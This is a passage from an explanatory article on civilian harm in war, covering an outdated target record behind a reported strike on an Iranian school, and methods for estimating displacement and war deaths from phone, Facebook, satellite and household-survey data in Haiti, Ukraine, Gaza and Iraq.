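A general from outside Central Command investigated and submitted findings in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), but the findings were still unpublished in late September. A US official told Cohen that they were delayed because the failures went back years and needed further investigation.

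CNN's sources also said that the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of its review, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. According to the sources, Central Command restricted the inquiry's findings to a handful of officers while other commanders were still launching strikes. If other records had the same fault, the people using them may not have been told what to look for. Central Command does not appear to have announced any change to its databases or approval rules, and in July about two dozen Democratic senators were still asking what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a recurrence.

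The UN mission, a group of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, reported on 17 September. The experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact rather than collateral damage from the attack on the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

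That conclusion fits the account of an outdated record, since a missile aimed at a supposed barracks would also land where planners intended. The legal disagreement is about what they should have known. Just Security, writing before CNN reported on the alerts, argued that the strike breached the duty to verify targets but that a war crimes prosecution for intentionally attacking a civilian object would probably fail. It considered a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, but thought commanders would be hard to hold responsible unless someone had specifically warned them that the classification was wrong. The reported alerts come closer to such a warning than anything public in March, but they told commanders that the record was old, not that the building was a school.

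### A date, an expiry rule and a consequence

Each fact in a target record needs its own date, which should be the last time someone observed it. The date of the latest edit is the wrong one to use, because correcting the spelling of a street can make a record look new even if nobody has checked the building's function for a decade. In Minab, the conversion was complete by 2016 at the latest, so nobody can have correctly confirmed a military function after that.

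An expiry rule says how old a fact may get before someone has to check it again. If a site has the same chance *h* of changing function every year, then:

share of records still right after *t* years = (1 − *h*)^*t*

If *h* were 1 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, about 96 of every 1,000 records would be wrong after ten years. To keep the share of wrong records below 2 per cent, analysts would have to check each site every two years. Nobody has published a real value for *h*, but an agency could estimate it from its own re-checks. If 20 of 500 sites had changed over four years, *h* would be about 1 per cent. A limit as long as five years would also have been enough in Minab, because the record would have expired by 2021.

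It must also be possible to expire a record early. The analyst who recognised the school should have been able to mark the record as disputed from whatever tool they were using, blocking its use until someone resolved the question.

According to CNN, the Pentagon already had dates and alerts, but they had too little effect because a senior officer could approve an expired target without anyone looking at the site. Such approvals easily become a habit. If 96 of 1,000 old records are wrong, an officer who approves every expired target is right about nine times out of ten, and most of the errors probably don't involve a school.

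A stronger rule would change an expired record's label from military to "function unknown". Analysts would then have to include the building's occupants in the casualty estimate, using the density for its most crowded plausible use. The invented school would go from 0 to 200 expected casualties, and the strike would need either very senior approval or a current look at the building. The rule would delay attacks on many real barracks, but whoever wants the strike would have to do the checking. It would probably go further than the law requires. Under the treaty rule that Just Security cites, a building is presumed to be in civilian use in case of doubt only if it is normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and a military lawyer could argue that a former barracks is not.

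Software could also compare the target list with the no-strike list, public maps and school websites. This check would have been useful in Minab, where the school was easy to find online. An enemy could abuse it by labelling a barracks as a school on a public map, so a person should review each match before deciding whether to remove the target.

### The cost of re-checking thousands of sites

A rough calculation suggests that analysts have time to check fixed sites, though the usual defence of skipping checks is that there are too many sites and too little time. If 3,000 sites need checking and an analyst takes 20 minutes to compare a recent image with the record for each, the work takes 1,000 hours, or two days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. Spread over a two-year cycle before a war, it comes to six sites per working day, which one person could check in two hours. The Defense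 Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands.

Keeping records current takes more than a glance at an image for some sites, especially where the changes are inside the building, and the agencies have to maintain records for many countries at once. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had long been a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. It also cites the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Agencies seem to put off updates for years to do more urgent work, and by the first day of a war it is too late to catch up.

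Even then, planners can postpone a strike on a fixed target until someone has checked it, because the building will still be there next week. The people and equipment inside may be gone by then, which is a fair reason to strike some bases at once, but a weaker one when planners know the building only from a ten-year-old record.

Military priority is also a poor guide to which records to check first. Analysts would do better to rank records by multiplying the chance of a strike, the chance that the record is wrong, and the number of civilians at risk if it is. Fixed sites listed for first-day strikes would rank near the top. If planners intend to strike all 3,000 sites and one is really a school with 200 people inside, the 1,000 hours of checking would prevent 200 casualties, or one for every five hours of an analyst's time.

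## Measuring where people have gone during a war

Analysts can often check what a building is from a recent image, but the image seldom shows how many people are inside. Aid agencies have a similar problem when they decide where to send food and water, and researchers have spent more than fifteen years trying to update population figures while people are still moving. Unlike armed forces, these researchers publish their methods and sometimes compare their results with independent data. Their work is the best public evidence of how well prewar population figures can be updated.

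### Phone records after the Haiti earthquake

In January 2010 an earthquake struck Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. For *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements* (2011), Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues obtained anonymous records from the country's largest mobile operator, showing which tower handled each SIM card's calls. On the day of the earthquake, 809,573 of the SIM cards they followed were in the capital, which had 2.6 million people, so the researchers counted each card as 3.2 people. Nineteen days later, 197,484 of those cards were outside the capital, so they estimated that 630,000 people had left.

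A later UN survey of 2,500 households found a similar pattern of destinations. The Haitian government counted people leaving by bus and ship. Its total for 17 February, 511,405, was only 12 per cent below the phone estimate of 580,000, but its breakdown by destination was badly wrong. For two provinces, it gave fewer arrivals than the number of SIM cards that had moved there.

In their study of the January 2010 Haiti earthquake, Bengtsson and colleagues left out any SIM card that made no calls in the last month of the study, to exclude phones lost or destroyed in the earthquake. That was sensible in hindsight, but in February nobody could have known which silent phones would be used again. The first results reached aid workers four months after the Haiti earthquake, according to *Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data*, a study of the 2015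 earthquake in Nepal.

### Counting Facebook users in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and for some weeks nobody could safely run surveys in much of the country. Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data*, turned to the tool that Facebook offers advertisers, which gave anyone with an account the number of active users in a place, by age and sex. They collected these counts every day for each *oblast*, the largest type of Ukrainian region, and started with a ratio:

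user ratio = Facebook users at the start ÷ residents before the war

first estimate of residents now = Facebook users now ÷ user ratio

This is the same calculation as the phone formula that soldiers and journalists described in Gaza, because dividing by the user ratio is the same as multiplying the prewar residents by users now ÷ users at the start. Both parts of the baseline were weak. The resident figures were projections from a 2001 census, and the starting number of users dates from 25 February, the day after the invasion, because Facebook supplies no past counts.

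Leasure and colleagues then added a correction that the Gaza formula, as described, does not have. Border authorities were counting the people who left Ukraine, so the regional estimates had to add up to the prewar population minus the net number who had crossed:

correction = (prewar national population − net number who left) ÷ sum of the first estimates

Suppose a country has an eastern and a western region, each with 1 million residents. The east has 200,000 Facebook users and the west has 100,000. A few weeks into a war, the east has 90,000 users and the west has 125,000. At the prewar ratios of residents to users, the first estimates are 450,000 people in the east and 1,250,000 in the west, or 1.7 million in all. If 130,000 people have left the country, the total should be 1.87 million, which is 1.1 times as many. Multiplying both estimates by 1.1 gives final estimates of 495,000 in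 the east and 1,375,000 in the west.

The correction works well when phones fail at the same rate everywhere, but it can mislead when the rates differ. If nobody moves but half the east's users lose their connection, the first estimates are 500,000 people in the east and 1 million in the west. The correction is then 1.33, which gives 667,000 in the east and 1,333,000 in the west, so about 333,000 people who are still at home in the east appear to have fled.

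Leasure and colleagues ran the calculation separately for men and women in each five-year age group. They inferred the number of children from the number of women aged 20 to 49, because young children are not on Facebook. They estimated that 5.3 million people had left their home oblast by 14 March and 6.2 million by 21 June.

### How good the agreement was

The main check was a telephone survey by the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency. Leasure and colleagues report that their national estimates agreed with the survey, and that this helped the UN decide to raise its official figure for people displaced inside Ukraine from about 1.6 million to 6.48 million in mid-March. Their estimate came within 18 per cent of the survey in the first three weeks of the invasion, which is impressive and far better than the official figure it helped to replace.

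But some of the agreement may be luck, because two errors in the Facebook method could partly offset each other. The method misses moves within an oblast, which the survey includes, and this lowers its total. It also seems to count refugees, whom IOM did not interview, and this would raise it. In the example above, the east lost 505,000 people, but only 375,000 of them reached the west and the rest went abroad. Leasure and colleagues measured internal displacement by adding up the regional losses, so if they applied their equations as published, their total includes people who had left Ukraine. Nearly 6 million people crossed the border in the first two months, so the number of refugees counted could be large.

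The border counts cannot serve as a check, because the method forces its total to match them. The population baseline cannot serve as one either, because IOM multiplied its survey percentages by the same UN population figures that Leasure and colleagues used. An error in those figures would affect both estimates alike.

The method was least reliable where the fighting was worst. User counts for the Donetsk and Luhansk oblasts dropped to zero on 12 March, and the researchers reused the previous day's numbers from then on. In Kherson, the estimates show 528,000 people, or 52 per cent of the population, leaving by 14 May and 522,000 of them returning by 17 May. The researchers think Russian roadblocks turned people back, which is plausible, but a network failure lasting a few days would have produced the same figures.

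### Surveys and phone-app locations

IOM calls randomly chosen phone numbers, asks people whether the war has driven them from home, and multiplies the share who say yes by the population baseline. At the end of 2022, IOM (2022) interviewed 2,002 adults, enough to produce estimates for Kyiv and five large regions. By late 2025 the sample had grown to 40,001, according to IOM's *Internal Displacement Report* (2025), and IOM now publishes profiles of individual oblasts. In August 2026, AMES News' *Displaced Ukrainians struggling with basic needs* (2026) reported IOM's latest figure of 3.9 million displaced people, about 12 per cent of the population.

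At that share, if the sample were perfectly random, the estimate would fall within about 460,000 people of the true number in 19 surveys out of 20 with 2,000 respondents, and within about 100,000 with 40,000. However, the larger survey took ten weeks and reached about one person in every 800, so it would most likely have reached nobody in a block of flats with 60 residents.

Phone apps that record their users' locations offer much finer detail. For *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine*, Iradukunda, Rowe and Pietrostefani (2025) bought the locations of 25 million devices from a data vendor. They counted the place where each device spent more than half its nights as its home, then applied the same user ratio and border correction as Leasure and colleagues. They could track only 6 million of the devices from before the invasion to after it.

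The researchers estimated that in early August 2022, 11 million people were away from their home oblast, but more than 15 million were away from their home *raion*, a smaller district. The difference is people who moved within their oblast, whom oblast-level estimates miss. The researchers describe their estimates as reliable because they rise and fall with IOM's and Facebook's, but they had no independent figures for raions. They also estimated that just over 2 million people had returned home by late August, while IOM estimated 6 million. A second calculation from the same phones, closer to IOM's definition, showed returns falling to about 500,000, and they rejected it as unrealistic. That was reasonable, but it means they chose their method partly by whether the result looked right.

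*Dynamic Estimates of Displacement in Disaster Regions* (Pietrostefani, Mason and colleagues, 2025) also uses IOM's figures as the benchmark for phone and social media data. IOM's surveys are probably the best benchmark available, but they too rely on an old population baseline.

### Facebook counts in Gaza

Three researchers, two of whom had worked on the Ukraine study, applied a changed version of the method to Gaza. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure (2026), in *Leveraging High-Frequency Digital Data to Analyze Forced Displacement Dynamics*, dropped the prewar ratio for each area. People were moving so fast within such a small territory, they reasoned, that a local ratio would soon describe residents who had gone elsewhere. They divided up Gaza's total adult population, adjusted for deaths and departures, by each governorate's share of current Facebook users:

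adults in a governorate = adults in Gaza × (users in the governorate ÷ users in Gaza)

Most of Gaza's five governorates have hundreds of thousands of people. If researchers no longer trusted prewar local ratios for areas that large, there is good reason to doubt the ratios for the 620 much smaller sectors in the Israeli model.

The estimates show up to 70 per cent of the population displaced. Between 14 October and 20 November 2023, the number of adults in the Gaza governorate fell by 412,000, or 73 per cent of the prewar number. The number in Rafah, in the south, peaked at 979,000 on 7 February 2024, which was six times its prewar number and 85 per cent of all adults in the Gaza Strip.

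That last figure looks too high. It leaves about 173,000 adults for the other four governorates together, although the same method put roughly 200,000 in the two northern ones alone in November. More people may have fled south in between. But if phones in the north and in Khan Younis lost service while Rafah's kept working, the formula would have counted people still in those areas as being in Rafah. Darin and colleagues acknowledge that uneven outages bias the estimates for individual governorates.

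The estimated total of displaced people tracked figures from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In the first three months it was closer to the number of people in UNRWA's shelters, and later it was closer to UNRWA's much higher estimate of everyone displaced. This is weaker evidence than steady agreement with one of those figures would be. The data leave out all moves within a governorate and children under 13, who make up 40 per cent of the population. The method did not detect people leaving Rafah faster after Israel's ground invasion began there on 6 May. The series ended nine days later, when Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped offering counts by users' current location.

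### Tents, cars and damage seen from above

Satellites do not depend on anyone's phone. *Analysis of Makeshift Sites*, a humanitarian brief whose full title is *Analysis of Makeshift Sites Population Movement During the Gaza City Offensive* (2025), sets out a simple calculation. An analyst outlines a group of tents on an image and estimates how much of the outline they cover, and then:

people = (outlined area × share covered ÷ average shelter size) × median people per shelter

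If a site covers 10,000 square metres, tents fill 40 per cent of it, an average tent takes up 20 square metres and the median tent holds six people, the site has 200 tents and 1,200 people. If tents really fill half the site and hold eight people each, the site has 2,000 people.

Between 22 August and 5 October 2025, the brief's estimates show about 136,000 people leaving makeshift sites in northern Gaza and about 159,000 arriving at sites further south. The extra 23,000 had probably been living in buildings, where the method could not count them. Estimating a total requires the average number of people per shelter, but the brief uses the median, which it describes as more realistic when a few shelters are very crowded. If five tents hold 4, 5, 5, 6 and 15 people, multiplying the median by the number of tents gives 25 people, but 35 live there. The brief also leaves out scattered tents and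 reports exact changes, such as 133,816 people, without a range. It does call its figures "indicative only" and recommends checks on the ground.

Researchers have also counted cars as a proxy for people. Rufener, Ofli and colleagues, in *Estimation of internal displacement in Ukraine from satellite-based car detections*, used more than 1,000 images of Ukrainian cities. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026) reports plausible parallels between car counts and recorded displacement in Syria. It also reports that car counts are a poor guide where few people own cars, and that clouds and missing images leave gaps.

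Damage to buildings is an unstable proxy for population movement. In Gaza between December 2023 and late January 2024, Darin and colleagues found that damage rose one or two days after people left a governorate, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. After that, the correlations fell below 0.35. Night-time light, like phone data, disappears when the power fails, even if nobody has left.

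### Treating silent phones as unknown

In their typhoon study, Idzalika and colleagues report a range for the share of people displaced, whereas the Gaza formula counts every missing phone as a person who has gone. On the day the storm hit the town of Aparri in September 2025, they found 6.7 per cent of subscribers away from where they would normally be, while another 12.3 per cent did not appear anywhere. The displaced share was therefore between 6.7 per cent, if none of the missing had fled, and 19.0 per cent, if all of them had. A conventional range that reflected only ordinary daily variation would have run from 5.8 to 7.6 per cent, which is far too narrow if many of the missing had fled.

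The same approach would change the result for the invented Gaza sector that had 1,000 active phones before the war and has 250 now. Suppose towers elsewhere detect 300 of the missing phones. The owners of the other 450 may have left, or they may be at home with flat batteries. The share remaining is therefore between 25 and 70 per cent, and a house of ten holds between 2.5 and 7 people on average. The range doesn't account for people gathering in a few houses, but it would stop an officer from mistaking an outage for an evacuation. However, analysts have to follow individual phones, because a count for each sector cannot distinguish a phone that has moved from one that has gone silent.

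### Population maps with a range for every cell

Some population maps give a range for each small square of land. *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints* (2021) describes a map of the western Democratic Republic of Congo that gives a population estimate and a measure of uncertainty for cells about 100 metres wide. The map comes from a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with data, in this case household surveys and building outlines, to estimate how probable each possible value is.

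Population maps commonly show only the estimate, so most users never see the uncertainty (*Puffin*, 2026). *Puffin* introduces a method for splitting population totals for one-kilometre squares into 100-metre cells. On its map of Berlin, uncertainty is close to zero on empty land and highest in built-up areas, where most air strikes on a city would fall.

The most useful result for strike planners comes from a test on gun violence data from the United States. Only 3 per cent of census blocks had recorded any incident, so the data resemble a district where a few buildings are packed and most are empty. Puffin's best guesses were hardly better than giving every block the average for its area, but its ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. A model can therefore estimate its uncertainty about rare concentrations accurately without being able to locate them.

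Like Oak Ridge's ranges for building occupancy, these describe the conditions in which the data were collected. A 100-metre cell in a dense city may also contain dozens of buildings.

### From a district to a building

| Method and place | Smallest area estimated | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator records, Haiti | Commune | Household survey, by province |
| Facebook users, Ukraine | Oblast | IOM survey, national total |
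| Phone-app locations, Ukraine | Raion | IOM survey and Facebook estimates, none for raions |
| Facebook users, Gaza | Governorate | UNRWA figures, total for Gaza |
| Tents in satellite images, Gaza | Neighbourhood | None reported |
| Operator records, Philippines | Municipality by default | None |

None of these checks covers an area smaller than a province or an oblast, so they reveal little about accuracy for a single building. Random errors cancel out as an area grows. The invented sector has an average of 2.5 people per building and a variance of 43.75. If the number in each building varied independently, the typical error of the average would be 265 per cent for one building, 19 per cent for 200 buildings and under 3 per cent for 10,000. In practice, outages that affect a whole district at once also cause errors, and these do not cancel out.

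If a district has filled up as Rafah did, planners should raise the density figures for its homes and schools. But if a district has lost 73 per cent of its people, planners should not lower the figure for a particular house on that basis, because a whole family may have stayed there.

### Data that serve aid and targeting

A map that helps an aid agency send water to displaced people can also help an army attack them or block their escape. Leasure and colleagues warn of both dangers when researchers map people in fine detail and near real time, and they relied on UN colleagues to help weigh the risks.

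Researchers' caution gives people only limited protection, because others can get similar data. Until May 2024, anyone with a Facebook account could have collected the same user counts. Data vendors still sell phone-app locations, and Iradukunda and colleagues' contract forbids them to name their vendor. Armed forces that control a phone network can locate people without either source.

Fear of being targeted may also make the data less accurate. Where people believe that phones attract strikes, some will switch them off or leave them behind. A phone switched off out of fear lowers the civilian harm estimate just as a dead battery does, and an aid agency using the same data would send too little food. None of these studies measured how often this happens, and doing so would be hard because the most frightened people would be the first to drop out of the data.

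Idzalika and colleagues propose safeguards for mobile operator data. Under their proposal, the operator replaces phone numbers with codes and keeps the only key, and analysts work in a secure system. They would publish no figures for areas smaller than a municipality and leave out very small counts. These rules matter because four recorded places and times are enough to identify 95 per cent of individuals. Leasure and colleagues want laws that would let users agree explicitly to research use, since Facebook's users had consented only to marketing.

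Such rules make it much harder to find one person or one house, but an army could still cite a published municipal count as evidence that an area had emptied. Preventing that would require limits on how the data is used. Aid agencies could, for example, write into an agreement that nobody may use shared data to lower a civilian harm estimate without observing the building, although they would struggle to enforce it.

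The main argument for sharing location data is speed. During Haiti's cholera outbreak in October 2010, Bengtsson and colleagues already had a working arrangement with the mobile operator. They sent aid agencies maps of where people were going within 12 hours of receiving the data, and the operator texted health advice to phones that had passed through the outbreak area. Leasure and colleagues' figures were the only data-driven estimates available in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine. They argue that companies, researchers and aid agencies should agree on terms before the next crisis. The case for sharing is strong for district totals, because they help aid agencies a great deal and give little to an army that already tracks phones. It is much weaker for maps that show single shelters, because a leak could get people killed.

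## Estimating war deaths from household surveys

Checking whether estimates of civilian harm are too low requires knowing how many people died. In most wars no office records every death, so researchers visit a sample of homes, ask who has died and scale the answers up to the whole country. This gives a death toll for a region or a war, but it cannot show how many people a single strike killed. Still, the scaling relies on prewar population figures, as automated estimates do, and survey researchers publish ranges that others can test. In Iraq, two published ranges for the same deaths did not overlap.

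### From a few streets to a national toll

Researchers choose places at random, giving a higher chance to places where more people live. In each one, interviewers visit a cluster, or group of neighbouring households, because twenty interviews on one street need only one journey on dangerous roads. They ask who lived in the household on a given date and who has since been born, moved away or died. Two steps turn the answers into a toll:

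death rate = deaths reported ÷ person-years lived

total deaths = death rate × population × years

A person-year is one person living for one year, so 100 people followed for two years make 200. The total includes people who would have died in peacetime. To remove them, researchers estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number they would expect without the war, whether from a bomb or from the lack of a hospital:

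excess deaths = (wartime death rate − prewar death rate) × population × years

A hypothetical country of one million people has been at war for two years. Interviewers visit 10 clusters of 100 people, covering 2,000 person-years, and hear of 20 deaths. That is a rate of 10 per 1,000 person-years, or an estimated 20,000 deaths across the country over the two years. If the prewar rate was 4 per 1,000, about 8,000 people would have died anyway, and the other 12,000 deaths are excess.

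Suppose the clusters reported 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 6 deaths. Statisticians use the differences between clusters to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval. If they repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals should contain the true number. Here the interval for the toll is about 10,000 to 30,000. Forty clusters that varied as much would narrow it to between 15,000 and 25,000. In a small sample, one cluster can also change the estimate a lot. Without the street that reported six deaths, the estimate falls to about 15,600.

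None of this accounts for an error in the population total. If the figure of one million comes from an old census and only 800,000 people lived in the country, the toll is 16,000, and surveying more clusters would not reveal the mistake.

Errors from an old map are less obvious. Suppose 300,000 of the million have fled to camps that the map does not show, where the death rate is twice as high. The true toll is then 26,000, but interviewers who follow the map would still estimate about 20,000. With 10 clusters, the range of 10,000 to 30,000 includes the true toll. Using 40 clusters narrows the range to 15,000 to 25,000, which excludes it, because the extra interviews still miss the camps.

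### Four surveys of Iraq

Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Al-Mustansiriya University in Baghdad published two surveys of Iraq in The Lancet. For the first, in 2004, interviewers visited 988 households in 33 clusters. The researchers estimated 98,000 excess deaths in the 18 months after the US-led invasion of March 2003, with a range of 8,000 to 194,000. They left out one cluster in Fallujah, where the fighting was so heavy that including it would have added about 200,000 deaths.

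For the second survey, published in October 2006, interviewers visited 1,849 households in 47 clusters. The researchers, led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins, estimated 654,965 excess deaths by June 2006, 601,027 of them violent. President George W. Bush dismissed the finding as not credible, according to Pacific Standard's *Counting the Dead Freighted with Controversy, Part 2*.

The Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries ran with the World Health Organization, was much larger, reaching 9,345 households in 971 clusters. Its results, published in January 2008, estimated 151,000 violent deaths over almost exactly the same period.

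For *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013) drew 100 clusters from LandScan, a population map made by Oak Ridge, the laboratory that also produced the US density tables. In each cluster they picked a starting rooftop from satellite images, and interviewers visited 20 households in mid-2011. The researchers discarded two clusters where the teams could not follow the protocol. They found 4.55 deaths per 1,000 person-years during the war and 2.89 before it. Applying the difference of 1.66 to a population averaging about 29 million over eight and a third years gives their estimate of 405,000 excess deaths.

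| Survey | Clusters | Deaths estimated | Central estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet, 2004 | 33 | Excess, to September 2004, without Fallujah | 98,000 | 8,000–194,000 |
| Lancet, 2006 | 47 | Excess, to June 2006 | 655,000 | 393,000–943,000 |
| Lancet, 2006 | 47 | Violent, to June 2006 | 601,000 | 426,000–794,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, 2008 | 971 | Violent, to June 2006 | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
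| Hagopian and colleagues, 2013 | 98 | Excess, to June 2011 | 405,000 | 48,000–751,000 |

The two ranges for violent deaths to June 2006 cannot both contain the true number, because one ends at 223,000 and the other starts at 426,000. The 2006 range may have been too narrow, since a few very violent clusters accounted for many of the deaths. The statisticians Michael Rosenblum and Mark van der Laan recalculated it with a method designed for small, lopsided samples and got 293,000 to 988,000. That still starts 70,000 deaths above the top of the other range, so sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. At least one of the surveys must have had an error that its range did not cover.

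### Main streets

One possible source of error is how interviewers chose households in 2006. According to the published account, they picked a random main street, then a random street crossing it, then a random house on that cross street. Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2008) argued that this method favours homes near main streets, where people are more likely to encounter violence, and so inflates the estimated death toll. They called this main-street bias.

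A simplified version of their reasoning fits in one line. Let *s* be the share of people who live on streets the procedure can reach, and let *r* be how many times higher their risk is than everyone else's:

estimated toll ÷ true toll = *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

If a third of people live on such streets and face three times the risk, the estimate is 1.8 times the true figure. Getting from 151,000 to 601,000 requires a ratio of about 4, which would happen if, say, only a tenth of people lived within reach and faced six times the risk. In this version the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ *s*, so the bias depends mainly on how many streets the interviewers could never have picked.

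The value of *r* also depends on how much people move about. Someone who lives on a quiet lane but shops on the main street shares some of the main street's danger, which shrinks *r*. A companion paper, *Sampling bias in systems with structural heterogeneity and limited internal diffusion* (Onnela, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), derives a general correction for surveys of communities whose members seldom mix.

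When critics raised the point in 2006, Burnham's team replied that interviewers had included residential streets that did not cross a main road in the draw. If so, *s* was close to 1 and the bias was small. But the published description did not mention this step, and outsiders had no record of the streets to check it against. Hagopian and colleagues later plotted the 2006 Baghdad clusters on a map of civilian deaths in leaked US military logs and saw no pattern. This is somewhat reassuring about which districts the team visited, but the map is too coarse to distinguish a main street from a lane behind it.

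Spagat (2024), in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, makes a similar complaint on a larger scale about the 2004 survey, whose clusters lay along a few primary roads and missed seven of Iraq's 18 governorates entirely. The survey's researchers have said that they surveyed every place the random draw selected and never substituted an easier one. Both can be true if the draw itself left those governorates out.

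The epidemiologist Klim McPherson defended the 2004 survey in the British Medical Journal, writing that its estimates were imprecise to a known extent and that "to confuse imprecision with bias is unjustified." The distinction is sound, but it supports the survey's estimates only if the clusters resembled the rest of Iraq, which Spagat disputes.

### What the inquiries decided

The American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham in February 2009 after an eight-month inquiry. Burnham, who was not a member, had declined to disclose the wording of the questions, the explanations given to respondents or the outcome for each household selected, according to History News Network's *Public-Opinion Researchers Censure Hopkins Scholar Over Findings on Iraqi Deaths*. The team had released data in 2007, but to only some researchers.

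Johns Hopkins then barred Burnham for five years from leading research on human subjects. Interviewers had recorded information that identified respondents, although Burnham had told the university's review board that they would not. The school still stood by the survey's results, according to Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009).

The two inquiries covered disclosure and confidentiality, so neither settled whether the toll was right. Spagat also cites evidence from his own earlier work that interviewers fabricated data, and writes that the university did not investigate it. A smaller anomaly is that one cluster lists 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the period the survey was meant to cover. Each death in the sample represents about 2,000 in the country, so those 24 account for roughly 50,000 of the total.

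The survey's defenders have two fair points. A letter to The Lancet, quoted in Pacific Standard, noted that politicians who rejected the survey had applauded studies that used identical methods elsewhere. Also, interviewers in 2006 asked for death certificates for 87 per cent of deaths, and more than nine in ten of the households they asked produced one. Households would not usually have certificates for deaths they had invented. However, certificates don't show whether the interviewers visited the right streets, and outsiders have to take the interviewers' word that they saw them.

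The strongest evidence against the 2006 toll comes from the 2013 survey, because Burnham co-authored it. Spagat calculated from its data that 110,000 people had died violently by mid-2006, compared with 670,000 from the earlier survey's data. Hagopian and colleagues suggest that their sampling may have avoided biases that overrepresented deaths in the Lancet surveys. They also suspect their own count is low, since relatives may forget or conceal deaths and many bereaved families had left Iraq. For these omissions to explain the gap, the 2013 survey would have had to miss five in six violent deaths, which is hard to believe.

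The Iraq Family Health Survey also has weaknesses. Interviewers skipped 115 of its 1,086 planned clusters for safety. The researchers filled the gap with ratios from Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies deaths from news reports, morgues and other records. They then multiplied the result by about 1.6 because they estimated that households had reported only 62 per cent of deaths, although they warned that this calculation assumes a stable population, which Iraq did not have. Without either adjustment, Spagat calculates, the estimate is 73,000, which is below the published range.

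Spagat concludes that the true toll lies within the range of a consistent group of sources and close to the Iraq Body Count figures, with combatants added. For mid-2006, this group's estimates run from 62,000 to 150,000. The agreement is impressive, but the highest estimate comes from the adjusted Iraq Family Health Survey, which used Iraq Body Count data and so is not independent confirmation. Hagopian and colleagues think tallies like Iraq Body Count miss most deaths. They cite a comparison in which it had recorded fewer than one in four of the deaths in the leaked military logs.

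### The prewar death rate

Estimates of excess deaths in Iraq depend heavily on the prewar death rate, while estimates of violent deaths barely do, because few Iraqis died violently in the months before the invasion. The 2013 survey estimated a prewar rate of 2.89 deaths per 1,000 people per year, with a range of 1.56 to 4.04. If the wartime rate is held at 4.55, the low end of that range gives about 730,000 excess deaths and the high end about 125,000. Most of the survey's wide range of 48,000 to 751,000 excess deaths therefore comes from uncertainty about the prewar rate. The sampled households had lived roughly 14,000 person-years before the war, so the estimate of that rate is based on only about 40 deaths.

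Even that range assumes that people remembered prewar and wartime deaths equally well. Interviewers in 2011 asked about deaths as far back as 2001. If families had forgotten a quarter of the prewar deaths and none of the later ones, the true prewar rate would be 3.85 and the excess would fall from 405,000 to about 170,000. Hagopian and colleagues considered their results robust provided that forgetting affected both periods. They also did not allow for the general decline in death rates over the decade. Doing so would have lowered the number of deaths expected without a war and raised the estimated excess.

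The 2006 survey had put the prewar rate at 5.5, almost twice as high. Subtracting that from the 2013 survey's wartime rate would make it seem that the war had reduced deaths. The two teams interviewed different households after different lengths of time, so their figures can't be mixed. A baseline works best when it comes from the same interviews as the wartime rate, because some errors then affect both and partly cancel.

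The 2013 survey also relied on old population figures. Iraq's last full census was in 1987, with a partial one in 1997. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably did not represent the 1.1 million people living in camps or occupied buildings after fleeing their homes. They found that the sample's spread across the governorates roughly matched official figures, but those figures were projections from the same censuses and could not show where people had gone.

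They added 55,805 deaths for families who had left the country, which raised the total to about 461,000. They divided 2 million emigrants by the average household size of 5.34 and assumed that 14.9 per cent of these households had lost someone, the rate found in a study of Iraqi refugees in Syria. This correction is better than ignoring the emigrants, but it counts all of those deaths as excess, including some that would have happened in peacetime.

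### The Gaza Mortality Survey

By the end of 2024 at least 80 per cent of Gaza's people had fled their homes at some point, and Israeli operations had closed the north and Rafah to interviewers. The survey in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked each household who had been living together on 6 October 2023, the day before the war, and what had become of each person. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, a polling institute in Ramallah, sent ten teams to 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025.

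All 200 clusters were in Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, the two governorates the teams could enter. Seventy came from 2017 census areas, 41 from schools and other public buildings used as shelters, and 89 from groups of tents. In the shelters and tents, the teams interviewed only families from Northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah. These families represented everyone from those three areas, including the 449,000 to 494,000 people who were still there.

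The interviewers recorded 393 violent deaths among 9,729 people. The raw sample had too many men and too many small households, so the researchers weighted each person so that the sample matched outside figures for age and sex, home governorate, household size and type of dwelling. Adding up the weights of the people who had died violently gave 75,200 deaths. The Gaza health ministry had listed about 49,090. The difference is close to the undercount that other researchers had inferred from overlapping lists.

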